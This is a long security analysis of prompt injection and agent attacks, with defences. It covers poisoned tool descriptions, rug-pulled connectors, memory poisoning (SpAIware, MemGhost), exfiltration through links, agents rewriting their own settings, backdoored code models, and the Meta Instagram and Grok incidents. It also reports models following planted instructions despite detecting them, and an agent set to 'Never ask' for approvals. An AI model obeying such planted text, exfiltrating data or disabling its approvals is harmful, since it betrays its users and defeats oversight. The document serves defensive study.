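Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that multiplying the failure rates of separate defences can greatly understate the risk of a successful attack. In the browser, added safeguards reduced attack success from 80.4% to 7.4%, so they failed against roughly 9% of the attacks that beat the model. In computer use, attack success without the safeguards was 78.6% after 200 attempts. The same 9% failure rate would have reduced this to about 7%, but the safeguards reduced it only to 57.1%. The repeated attempts probably gave attackers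 time to find text that beat both the model and the safeguards.

Operators can make a filter less likely to fail on the same attacks as the model by giving it different information than the model gets. Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe that reads the model's activations, and found that its scores agreed less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. They trained all of them on similar data, so the difference may come from the probe's access to the activations. A payment limit differs even more from the model because it doesn't use the text at all.

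A model can detect an attack and still comply with it. In six of Khodayari and colleagues' tests, a model identified the planted instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German. An alert therefore has to trigger a block in the application, because the alert alone may not stop the attack.

### Rate limits and suspended accounts

A filter is much more useful when each alert counts against the person who caused it. Willison considers a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless", because a determined attacker will look for the remaining 1%, and that is right if the attacker can keep trying. Over a hundred independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63%. If the platform suspends the account after five blocked attempts, the chance falls to 4.9%.

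Suspending accounts does little to stop attackers, who can open new ones or practise on their own copy of the application. It also does little against indirect injections, because the account belongs to the victim and the attacker may control only a web page. The operator could block the page instead, but the attacker can move the text elsewhere.

Automatic suspension might let an attacker shut down an assistant they can't fool. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge in which strangers emailed an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 to try to make it reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none succeeded. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes, which a rate limit could easily have caught. But the volume of emails and the assistant's own rapid activity triggered Google's fraud detection,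 which suspended the assistant's account. Restoring it took three days.

When the assistant processed emails in batches, a few obvious attacks made it more suspicious of the rest. Irarrázaval switched to processing each email separately to keep the experiment fair. An operator might want to keep that extra suspicion, although it could also make the assistant wrongly distrust legitimate emails in the same batch.

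### What a log can and cannot show

If planted text causes an agent to send data through a tool it is allowed to use, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. Anthropic warns that this leaves no sign of the attack to find afterwards, and therefore prefers to inspect tool results live despite the delay.

Investigators could trace a suspicious payment back to the bill that caused it if a more detailed log recorded the user's request, everything the agent read and where each item came from. But somebody first has to suspect the payment, perhaps because the customer complains. Such a log also contains private data and the attacker's text. If the company uses a language model to search its logs, the planted instructions reach that model too.

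Isolation can also hide activity. Cowork's virtual machine looks like a single closed process to a company's security software. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's event logs later, but Anthropic acknowledges that these don't replace live monitoring. A company might reasonably accept less visibility in exchange for stronger containment, provided it also monitors the network traffic and shared files outside the virtual machine.

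### Attacks found in the wild

Because successful attacks leave little trace, public reports mostly count attempts. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 15,387 injections after adding results from two search engines for internet-connected servers, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. Site owners wrote many of the injections to deter or identify automated readers. The largest group was meant to make models produce garbage, and only 13 injections were meant to steal data.

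The study then tested 13 models by having them summarize pages containing 100 of these injections. The models followed the planted instruction in about 1.6% of 5,200 trials. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models given plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the markup that shows which text is hidden, so a filter should inspect the page before that conversion. Removing invisible text would eliminate most of the injections in this study, since people could not see 87% of them.

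Google also searched Common Crawl for prompt injections and found mostly pranks, attempts to promote businesses and efforts to deter AI agents. The few attempts at theft were unsophisticated. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute numbers, so the increase in number could be small.

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported injections with more dangerous aims in March 2026. Of the injections it found, 14.2% tried to destroy data, and some pages tried to make agents send money. One scam advertisement contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve it, though the team knew of no confirmed case where such an attack had worked. The team classed 85.2% of injections as social engineering, but that category includes crude claims of "developer mode" as well as the polished business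 language that worries OpenAI. Plain visible text was the most common delivery method, at 37.8%, so removing hidden text would miss many of these attacks.

Counts of web pages are also a poor measure of how often agents encounter them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns, documented by the security company Zscaler, in which attackers pushed their pages up the search results. One page posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Web scans also miss private messages. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, October 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

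## Hardening add-ons, configuration files and memory

Filters treat web pages and emails as outside text, but outsiders can also influence an agent through material that it treats as its own, such as a tool's description, a project's settings, a saved memory or a report from another agent. Hardening means removing or securing the routes by which outsiders can change this material. A company can remove a route by banning add-ons it hasn't reviewed, or secure one by preventing the agent from editing its own settings.

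### Instructions in a tool's description

An agent chooses tools by reading their descriptions, which the application puts into the model's context before the model calls any tool. Whoever writes a description can therefore address the model directly, even if the user never needs that tool.

The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with WhatsApp in April 2025. The user had connected an agent to a legitimate MCP server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages, and to a second server that seemed to offer only trivia. The trivia tool's description contained instructions for using WhatsApp. When the user asked the agent to send a message, the agent sent the user's chat history to the attacker's number. The trivia tool never had to run, because the legitimate server supplied both the private data and the means of sending it. The application asked the user to approve the message,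 but the stolen text could be outside the visible part of the confirmation window.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and traced every attack on tool use to one cause, "principal trust inversion". In the WhatsApp case, the agent treated a stranger's tool description as if it had the user's authority. An application can reduce the risk by keeping unrelated servers in separate sessions. A permission rule that allowed messages only to the recipient the user had named would also have stopped the theft.

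### Why one approval is not enough

Invariant's trivia server showed a harmless description until the user approved it, then switched to a malicious one. Manipulating an MCP server that an agent already uses is called a "rug pull", a term Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 also uses. The switch is easiest with a remote tool, because it runs on someone else's computer and its owner can change it at any time.

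Ordinary updates make a malicious one hard to notice. The security company PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors for Claude and ChatGPT over six weeks. In that time, 37% of them changed and 1,686 new tools appeared, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Connectors Expand Security Risks for Enterprises* (2026).

| Connector | Tools at start | Tools at end | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropbox | 8 | 24 | Tools marked destructive rose from 0 to 4 |
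| Google Drive | 35 | 47 | Tools marked destructive rose from 9 to 16 |
| Miro | 5 | 31 | Tools that can write rose from 1 to 15 |
| Slack | 14 | 32 | Permission scopes rose from 1 to 34 |

These changes are not evidence of attacks. Slack's count of permission scopes may exaggerate the change, since a company can split one broad permission into many narrow ones. The new tools matter more, because someone who approved Dropbox when it had no destructive tools did not agree to the four it later gained.

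Developers normally protect themselves against tampered software by pinning versions, checking signatures and reviewing code. Anthropic points out that these measures address malicious code but not prompt injection. Pinning keeps a local tool from changing unnoticed, but it also delays security fixes, and a user can't pin a remote tool that someone else runs. A signature shows who published a file and that nobody has altered it since, but a dishonest publisher can sign a malicious tool. A reviewer may find hidden instructions in a tool's description, but only in the version under review. None of these measures controls what a tool later returns, so an application still needs to screen the results.

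For remote tools, the application could save each description at approval and ask the user again whenever it changes, but this might produce a lot of requests. PromptArmor reports one change every nine minutes across its collection, which is about 6,700 changes in six weeks, or 2.7 per connector. A user with ten average connectors would get 27 requests in that time. It would be better to leave new tools off by default and ask only when the user needs one that can write, delete or send. Even then, a server can change what a tool does without changing its description.

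Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its own directory. It advises treating all others as untrusted and running them on fake data first. Such a test would catch a tool that misbehaves immediately, but not one that misbehaves only after it has been approved, as Invariant's did.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, can load skills from a public site called ClawHub. In early 2026, the security company Koi examined 2,857 skills on the site and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. Almost all belonged to a single campaign. These skills posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers, and told the user to first install another program, which was malware that stole passwords and other data.

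In this attack, the user installed the malware, so the attacker didn't need to fool the model. A sandbox around the agent would have done little against a program that the user ran outside it. The site had to keep such skills out, but at the time almost anyone with a GitHub account could publish one. Users couldn't rely on popularity either, since the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly had pushed a test skill to the top of the rankings by faking downloads.

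O'Reilly told 404 Media that every useful capability of an agent also gives attackers an opening, and that better permissions, sandboxes and auditing can keep a compromise from becoming a catastrophe. Under least privilege, for example, a cryptocurrency tracker add-on couldn't read saved passwords.

### Settings that ran before the user agreed

A project's settings arrive with the project, without the separate installation an add-on requires, and some of them can run code. Claude Code, for example, supports hooks, which are commands that the application runs automatically at set points, such as the start of a session.

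Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code to Anthropic, three of which let code run before the user had consented. In the simplest case, a developer reviewing a proposed change could download a project whose settings file contained an attacker's hook. Claude Code read the settings during start-up, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so the attacker's command ran regardless of the answer. The other two flaws also involved processing input from the folder too early.

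Anthropic fixed all three by waiting until the user accepts the trust prompt before reading or running project settings. It advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its settings and accepting connections from programs on the same computer as they would requests from the internet.

Unlike prompt injection, this problem has an exact fix, because ordinary code controls the order of events. After the fix, protection depends on how the user answers the trust prompt, and a developer who downloaded a project to work on it will probably choose to trust it. The prompt would be more useful if it listed the commands the project would run.

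The repair also doesn't cover settings that change after the user has agreed. Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026) describes a flaw that the security company Intezer found in Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Hidden text on a web page could make Kiro rewrite its own tool settings and start an attacker's MCP server with the developer's privileges. Amazon has fixed this flaw, but to prevent others like it, an application has to keep the agent from writing to the files that determine its tools and permissions. Pillar Security's sandbox escapes show that the settings of neighbouring programs need the same protection.

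An attacker can also create a new agent. The AgentForger flaw let a phishing link open ChatGPT's Agent Builder with the attacker's instructions already filled in, and one click built and published an agent. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* explains that this agent inherited access to the email, calendar and storage that the employee who clicked had already connected. The Decoder reports that no new consent prompt appeared because those connections already existed. The instructions also set the agent's permissions to "Never ask", and the agent then checked the attacker's inbox for orders every five minutes. OpenAI fixed the flaw. Consent for one agent should not pass automatically to another, and text from a link should never turn off approvals.

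### Memories that outlast the session

Many assistants save facts about their users and load them into later conversations. In 2024, the researcher Johann Rehberger showed how an attack called SpAIware could exploit this in ChatGPT's Mac application. A document or website contained a planted instruction, and ChatGPT saved it as a memory. From then on, the application sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose address contained their text.

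OpenAI blocked this way of sending data out, but outsiders could still add text to ChatGPT's memory. In November 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported another technique that poisoned the memory when a user asked ChatGPT to summarize a website containing hidden instructions.

A planted instruction is worse if it is stored than if it disappears with the session, mainly because it gets more chances to work. Suppose it has a 5% chance of taking effect in each conversation that contains it. If the application loads it into 50 conversations and the chances are independent, the chance that it works at least once is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. The attacker doesn't need any further access during this time, a point Schneider makes in *Memory poisoning in AI agents* about a similar attack on Amazon's Bedrock Agents. By the time something goes wrong, the user may have forgotten the web page that caused it.

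Stored memory also weakens defences that work one session at a time. Under Meta's Rule of Two, an agent may read untrusted pages in one session and handle private email in another. If the agent saves a planted instruction to memory in the first session, it loads that instruction in the second, where it can also read private data and send email. Both sessions appear to follow the rule unless the application labels the memory as untrusted.

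An attacker can plant false facts in an assistant's memory instead of commands. Forcepoint's examples include a fake vendor, a fake support contact and a fake approval chain. A filter would probably miss a false account number for a regular supplier, which could misdirect every later payment to that supplier. According to Cisco, a coding agent with a poisoned memory could put passwords into production code.

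Companies already try to plant instructions in the memory of ordinary users' assistants. AlgeriaTech News' *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions* reports that Microsoft found more than 50 attempts by 31 companies within 60 days. Typically, a company's website had a "Summarize with AI" button that also instructed the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were trying to promote themselves, not steal anything. The figure counts attempts, so it doesn't show how many worked.

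An application could refuse to save memories once the agent has read outside text in the same session. That would have stopped SpAIware, but it would also stop the agent from remembering useful facts from a document. Showing the user each new memory keeps more of the feature, though people may not read the notices. Recording where each memory came from is more precise, because the application could then let the agent use a fact from a web page to answer a question but never to authorise a payment.

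Adversa AI lists two research designs for securing memory. In the first, a memory has only as much authority as its original source, even after the agent rewrites it, and no attack that tried to make outside text seem trusted by passing it through memory succeeded. The second adds cryptographic signatures to memory entries, and no attack using unsigned entries succeeded. Signatures stop direct tampering with the memory store, but on their own they would not have stopped SpAIware, because the application itself saved the attacker's instruction and would have signed it.

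Attackers can also steal the contents of a model's memory. Willison (2026) describes how Ayush Paul got Claude to leak stored facts about its user, although its web tool was supposed to visit only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. Paul used pages with a link for each letter of the alphabet, so each link Claude followed revealed one letter. Each choice among 26 letters can carry up to 4.7 bits, and a few choices can spell out a name.

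### Trusting another agent's report

In some systems, a sub-agent reads outside documents and passes only structured facts to the main agent, like the quarantined model in Willison's pattern. Anthropic warns that this can backfire if the main agent trusts the sub-agent's report more than an ordinary tool result, because an instruction planted in a document can gain authority when the sub-agent repeats it. The main agent should trust the report only as much as the document it came from.

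Agents can also pass on instructions through files they load at every start. The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) covers an experiment by Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL in which instructions spread between agents this way. The experiment supports Matthew Green's concern about worms. A one-paragraph warning to the agents cut the spread to near zero. But a warning works only if the model heeds it, and adaptive attackers have beaten other defences that only changed the prompt. Preventing agents from editing each other's start-up files would not depend on how the attacker words the instruction.

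Wording matters here because agents may defer to each other. Adversa AI cites research in which agents carried out harmful tasks after another agent described the tasks as already approved. An application can check its own records for the approval.

### The principles that eleven attacks broke

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven real attacks on agents, including SpAIware, and identifies the established security principles each violated. Its table lists 24 violations, and most attacks broke more than one principle.

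| Principle | Meaning | Attacks that violated it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Sensitive data must not reach places where it doesn't belong | 11 |
| Least privilege | A component gets only the access its task needs | 6 |
| Complete mediation | Every request passes through a check | 3 |
| Tamper resistance | Attackers cannot alter the trusted parts of the system | 2 |
| Human weak link | The design allows for mistakes by people | 2 |

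The paper's text lists least privilege among the principles violated in SpAIware, because the application could contact any server whether or not the user's request required it, but the corresponding cell in its table is blank. Counting SpAIware would raise the total for least privilege to seven.

These totals aren't estimates of how often each kind of failure occurs in real systems. The researchers call their cases "recent and representative", but the main text describes no sampling method. One of them is affiliated with Embrace The Red, Rehberger's blog, where most of the cases first appeared. The collection therefore reflects what one researcher looked for and was able to publish. Many of the attacks steal data, which violates secure information flow almost by definition, so the score of eleven out of eleven is less surprising than it looks.

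The table is more useful for seeing which defences would have mattered in a given case. Only two cases have a mark for tamper resistance, but both involve routes that hardening is meant to close. In SpAIware, outside text changed the memory. In the other case, the coding agent Amp could change its own settings and so run any command. Rehberger published the Amp flaw in August 2025, and Kiro turned out to have a very similar one almost a year later.

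### Had the repairs spread by July 2026?

The Kiro case suggests that vendors fix reported flaws without looking for the same flaw elsewhere. Four pieces of research from July 2026, on Claude's browser extension, poisoned memory, rigged models and PromptArmor's changing connectors, offer a further test of this. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) grouped them as evidence of one shared weakness.

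ClaudeBleed, an earlier flaw in the Claude for Chrome browser extension, let other extensions send Claude any prompt. In May, Anthropic limited other extensions to a fixed set of tasks (The Hacker News, 2026). The security company Manifold then found that another extension could still start any of nine preset tasks by simulating a click, because Claude for Chrome did not check whether a person had clicked. The tasks include reading Gmail and changing sales records in Salesforce. TechRadar notes that browsers already mark simulated clicks, so the missing check was simple.

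Manifold reported this on May 21, and IANS Research's *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Could Give Attackers Access to Gmail, Calendar* (2026) counts eight later releases that did not fix it. The attack still worked in version 1.0.80 on July 7. According to OffSeq, Anthropic had acknowledged the report and was tracking it as part of a broader issue. The May repair did reduce the possible damage, since attackers could no longer write their own prompts. The attack also works only if the user has installed a malicious extension, and by default the user still has to approve the task. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in that mode, and 9.6 if the user has let Claude act without asking.

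Researchers were still finding new attacks on memory. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) describes MemGhost, an attack meant to plant a memory without the user noticing. The attacker prepares the text on a stand-in agent and gets a single attempt at the real one. The researchers tested it on OpenClaw and on agents built with Claude Code's development kit, and against several defences, including one that makes memory changes visible to the user. Chu's survey of work up to April 2026 found no benchmark that measured attacks across sessions, a gap that the MemGhost researchers' benchmark helps to fill.

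PromptArmor's study doesn't describe an attack, but it shows that a single approval still covered tools created after the user gave it. In all four cases, someone trusted a click, a memory, a model or a connector without checking its origin or current state. Constantin's "one shared flaw" oversimplifies the cases. So does Adversa AI's claim that all four attacks entered through content the agent read, since a simulated click contains no text for the model to misread.

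That check is hardest to do on the model itself. Kaplan (2026), in *The Mole in the Model*, criticises companies that consider a free downloadable model safe because they run it on their own computers. Running it there keeps their prompts private, but the agent that uses the model still has access to the company's tools. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes models that inserted malicious code every time someone asked them to change the Linux kernel. One person trained them on a single graphics processor, taking between 14 minutes and a few hours for each.

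Unit 42 also warns that model files can contain hidden programs that run when a developer loads the file. A scanner can look for such programs, but in AISLE's case the malicious behaviour was in the model's parameters, so there was no separate code to find. Pinning and signing ensure only that everyone gets the same model, even if it has a backdoor. A company that can't rule out a backdoor has to review the code the model writes and restrict what its agent can reach.

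## Cases from social platforms

In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support assistant for access. The assistant could start a password reset, and the system behind it didn't check where the reset was being sent. The attackers didn't need a malicious add-on or a poisoned memory.

### How strangers reset Instagram passwords

Meta announced in March 2026 that it was extending AI support to all Facebook and Instagram accounts. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that the assistant could reset passwords and that account owners could not get past it to a human. Meta had presented the system as protection against account theft. In a March post quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta claimed that the AI could recognise a takeover from a combination of signs, such as a new location, a changed password and edits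 to the profile.

Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video of the attack that circulated on Telegram, a messaging service. The attacker's connection appeared to come from near the account owner's home town, which avoided suspicion. The attacker asked the assistant to link the account to a new email address, and the assistant sent a one-time code to that address. With the code, the attacker could set a new password. Some of the stolen accounts had short usernames that collectors buy. Others belonged to public figures, including the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Attackers also defaced the Obama White House account, but Meta disputes that they used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026).

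Word of the method spread on May 31, and Meta discovered the problem that day. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), which went to affected users, dates the abuse from April 17 to May 31, or 44 days. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* correctly gives the length as "more than six weeks", but this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* calls the abuse "months-long".

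The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 affected people, 30 of them in Maine. This figure is closer to a maximum, although some reports call it a minimum. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general about 37 users there, the company counted people whose password someone had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose account an outsider had probably entered. The real owners may have made some of those resets.

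Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Attackers could not log in to accounts that had it with the new password alone, although the reset itself was still faulty. The attackers said their method failed on these accounts, and Meta said the same in its letter. According to Krebs on Security, even codes sent by text message, the weakest form Instagram offers, would probably have been enough to stop the attack.

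### Was the assistant or the code at fault?

Meta maintains in its letter that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". It blames a bug in a separate code path, which did not verify that the address a person gave matched the one on the account. A spokesperson likewise told Gizmodo that internal checks had failed and that the AI agent was not the cause.

Critics blamed Meta's decision to let a chatbot handle account recovery. Willison (2026) objected that Meta had let its assistant skip through the whole process, and thought the attack barely counted as prompt injection. Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, argued that language models are not trustworthy enough for the task. He expected Meta to block this tactic but said the many others "cannot be blocked as a class". SecurityWeek called the assistant a confused deputy, because it had access to account management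 systems and the attackers did not.

These diagnoses are more compatible than they sound. A confused deputy problem requires both a privilege and a missing check, and Meta admits in its letter that the check was missing. Schneier is probably right that nobody can list every story that might persuade a chatbot. But without recognising any of the stories, Meta could have used a comparison in ordinary code to block the result they were all meant to produce, a reset link sent to a stranger's address.

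The phrase "functioned as intended" is generous to Meta. If the assistant was meant to pass on any address a visitor typed, its designers relied on a single check elsewhere to secure the account, and apparently never tested what happened when that check failed. One test with an unfamiliar address would have exposed the bug. Muhammad Yahya Patel of the security company Huntress told TechRadar that AI tools that can trigger password resets need the same access controls as any other privileged system.

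Better refusals would have helped much less than that comparison. An honest user who has lost an old email account would also ask the assistant to use a new one, perhaps in the same words. The assistant had no reliable way to tell attackers from honest users, since the attackers had faked the only outside clue, their location. Training it to refuse more often would have turned away some owners as well as some thieves, and the thieves could have tried again. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, compared the assistant to human support staff, whom callers also talk into handing over accounts.

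Account recovery fits poorly with the usual advice to run an agent with the user's permissions, because someone locked out of an account hasn't logged in and has no permissions for the agent to use. The agent has to act on the company's authority, so the checks around it matter more than they would for an agent that, for example, edits a logged-in user's profile.

Meta's letter describes a reset link sent to an address unconnected to the account. In the video, the attacker first asks the assistant to link a new address to the account. If the assistant can do this, a later check of the reset address against the account's records will pass. Linking an address therefore needs its own proof that the requester owns the account, such as a code sent to the old address.

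| Measure | Effect on these attacks | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Train the assistant to refuse suspicious requests | Stops some attempts | Attackers can retry, and some owners get refused |
| Send resets only to an address already on the account | Stops the reset, whatever the attacker writes | Owners who have lost that address need another route |
| Require a second factor at login | Makes the stolen password insufficient | Protects only accounts that have it |
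| Warn the old address and wait before linking a new one | Gives the owner time to object | Honest users wait, and some owners no longer read the old address |
| Raise an alert when a reset goes to an unknown address | Ends the abuse sooner | Does not save the first victims |

With the second measure, the assistant can do little more than an ordinary "forgot password" form for people who have lost their email account, who are among those most in need of help. Meta could send them to a slower process with stronger proof of identity, but such processes made Instagram's account recovery notoriously slow before Meta introduced the assistant.

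An alert would have been unusually easy to design, because no reset link should have gone to an address that wasn't on the account. A separate program that counted such links could have exposed the bug in April. If all 20,225 resets were hostile, they averaged about 460 a day, though the pace was surely uneven.

### What Meta changed

According to Meta's letter, the company disabled the tool on May 31 and cancelled the reset links it had produced. Meta then required the owners of affected accounts to authenticate again and choose new passwords. On June 5 it still planned to repair the address check before relaunching the tool, and by June 12 it had told users that the bug was fixed. It also promised to review similar recovery processes on its other platforms.

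Some evidence suggests that Meta's first response was incomplete. A Meta spokesperson said on Monday, June 1, that the company had fixed the problem, but The Next Web cites reports that more users lost their accounts on Tuesday and that members of the Telegram groups said the method still worked. Attackers may have entered those accounts before the fix, and people selling stolen usernames have a reason to exaggerate. But Meta may also have missed a second route.

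None of the repairs Meta listed involves retraining the model. The company fixed the code that determines who receives a link, which fits its claim that the fault lay there. But switching off the assistant was the quickest way to stop the attacks, which supports the critics' point.

### Grok's image limits

Many of the harmful requests on X were openly harmful, unlike the innocent-looking request at Meta. But the missing check at Meta was easy to write, while on X the same image tools were available through several products. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of women so that they appeared in bikinis or underwear, and Grok posted the results in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images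 in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate covers all sexualised images, so it does not show how many were made by altering a real person's photograph without consent.

On January 9, 2026, people who tagged Grok on X began receiving replies that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. The Verge reported that free users could still edit pictures with a button on X and in Grok's separate app and website. Requiring payment reduces the number of users and makes them easier to identify, but it does not stop the model from producing harmful images for those who pay.

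X announced stronger limits on January 14. It said it had blocked the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for subscribers as well as free users. It also said it would stop users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear through Grok on X in places where such images are illegal.

The announcement covered Grok on X. Within days, reporters at The Guardian used the standalone version to turn photographs of clothed women into videos of them undressing to bikinis, and posted the results on X. Nine Reuters reporters tested the Grok chatbot with photographs of themselves and one another. In the first round, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, often after the reporters had told it that the person shown did not consent. In a second round, later in January, it did so for 29 of 43. The lower rate could reflect a change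 at xAI or different prompts. Reuters also found that the Grok account on X had stopped posting such images in large numbers, so the block worked at that entry point.

Blocking one entry point doesn't change what the model can generate. People can still get a blocked image through the product with the weakest rules, and once somebody finds that product, others can follow. This breaks the first requirement of a reference monitor, that every action must pass through it. The remedy is to put a common check next to the image model, where requests from the X account, the app, the website and outside developers all arrive. Individual products could then add stricter rules but not remove the common check.

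A common check would still have to decide which images to block. A classifier can probably recognise a bikini, but it can't determine whether the person pictured consented. On X, the application can identify whose post a photograph came from, so it could refuse to edit pictures from other people's posts unless they had agreed, without judging the picture. Someone could save the photograph and upload it as their own, so this rule would mainly stop casual abuse, which was a large part of the problem.

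Location limits have a similar weakness. They depend on where the user appears to be, which Meta's attackers easily faked. They are also based on the location of the person making the image, even though the person shown in it may live in a country where making it is a crime.

Better refusals would have helped more here than at Meta. When the user states that the subject does not consent, the model has enough information to decline. Reuters tried the same or very similar prompts on chatbots from Google, OpenAI and Meta, and all of them refused. This is good evidence that existing training can stop the plainest requests, but weaker evidence about disguised ones, which the reporters were not trying to write.

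### The law on Grok's images

Regulators focused on the platform's duties. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act on January 12, 2026. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist order on January 16. The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act on January 26, partly to examine whether X had properly assessed the risks before it added Grok's features. A limit added in mid-January, after launch, does not resolve that question. Ireland's data protection regulator began its own inquiry in February.

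In the United States, the Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The act gave platforms until May 19, 2026 to set up a process to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Its definition requires nudity or sexual conduct, so it probably does not cover many of the bikini pictures. Removal also starts only after publication, when others may already have copied the image, so prevention still depends on the model and the checks around it.

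### Two changes to Grok's instructions

An application's model can misbehave without an outside attack. Two earlier failures of Grok came from changes to the instructions that xAI's own systems gave it.

On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of its reply bot on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

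Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and repeated antisemitic claims. In a statement on July 12, xAI traced this to an update to code upstream of the bot and said the fault was independent of the language model. For 16 hours, the update had added old instructions to Grok's prompt, including to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. Grok then echoed users' posts, including extremist ones. xAI removed the old code and restructured the system.

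The statements are xAI's own account, and xAI, like Meta, benefits from blaming something other than the model. That explanation is only partly convincing. xAI says the instructions led Grok to set aside its core values in order to be engaging, but a model with firmer refusals might have matched a user's tone without adopting the user's views on Hitler. Still, the instructions did come from outside the model, and removing them fixed the problem faster than retraining would have.

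The two incidents call for slightly different kinds of change review. In May, a software-enforced rule that no single employee can alter the live prompt would have been enough. In July, a reviewer who read only the main prompt could have missed the problem, because other code added the harmful lines later. Publishing the main prompt would not have revealed them either. The reviewer needs to see the complete text that reaches the model. The application can enforce this review by comparing the fixed part of that text with an approved copy each time it runs, and using the approved copy if they differ.

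Testing would have helped too. Before releasing an update, a company can run the new version on a set of hostile posts and compare its answers with the old version's. It can also release the update to a small share of users first. If xAI had applied the July update to only 1% of conversations, the same 16 hours would have produced roughly a hundredth of the bad replies.

Monitoring has to lead to a quick decision. Grok's replies were public, so users could see the failure as it happened, and xAI had promised a monitoring team in May. The update still stayed active for 16 hours. A bot that answers in public needs an off switch that the person on duty can use before anyone has found the cause.

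### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people mostly watch, opened in late January 2026. Many of its users ran OpenClaw, the personal agent whose add-on site had hosted malicious skills. Within days, the security company Wiz and the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly each found that outsiders could read and change the site's database.

Moltbook's site code contained a database key that every visitor's browser could see. This is normal for the database service Moltbook used, as long as the developer also sets rules about which records each visitor can access. Moltbook had not set those rules, so the key gave access to nearly everything in the database. Wiz found about 1.5 million authentication tokens, 35,000 email addresses, and private messages between agents, some of which contained keys to other services. Moltbook fixed the vulnerabilities within hours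 of Wiz's warning.

The figure of 1.5 million counts the tokens of registered agents. The database listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of roughly 88 agents each. The site did little to stop one person from registering agents in bulk, and it did not verify that an account belonged to an AI. The number of email addresses is a better measure of how many people the leak exposed.

The ability to change posts was potentially worse than the leak. Agents on Moltbook read one another's posts, so an attacker could have inserted instructions into a popular one and reached many agents at once. A stolen token would also have let the attacker post as an agent that others already followed. Wiz showed that it could alter a post, but did not show that anyone had used the flaw to manipulate agents. Refusal training might have protected some agents from planted instructions, but it could not have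 protected the tokens, which anyone could read without talking to a model.

Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, had said that he left all of the site's coding to AI. Human developers have long made the same mistake. A basic test of whether a visitor without an account could read users' records would have caught it.

### When a defence takes down the wrong account

Platforms can also fail by acting too strongly. On October 17, 2026, Instagram suspended the account of the No Kings Coalition, a group that opposes President Trump, during its nationwide demonstrations. The group was encouraging people to vote early in the midterm elections. According to its letter to Meta (No Kings Coalition, 2026), the suspension began at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time. The page became visible again at 3:03 p.m., but the organisers could not use the account until 5:41 p.m.

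Meta gave two explanations for the suspension. That evening, its spokesperson, Andy Stone, blamed a high rate of posting, sharing or commenting. The coalition replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours (Legum, 2026, *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*). On Sunday, Stone said that the main trigger had been a Claude tool reading profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the usual rate, in what he called "intense bursts" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Recent mistakes highlight the risks of AI*). Meta's systems classified this as bot traffic. Stone did not say which Claude tool was involved, who was running it or what it was for (Business Standard, 2026, *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta*).

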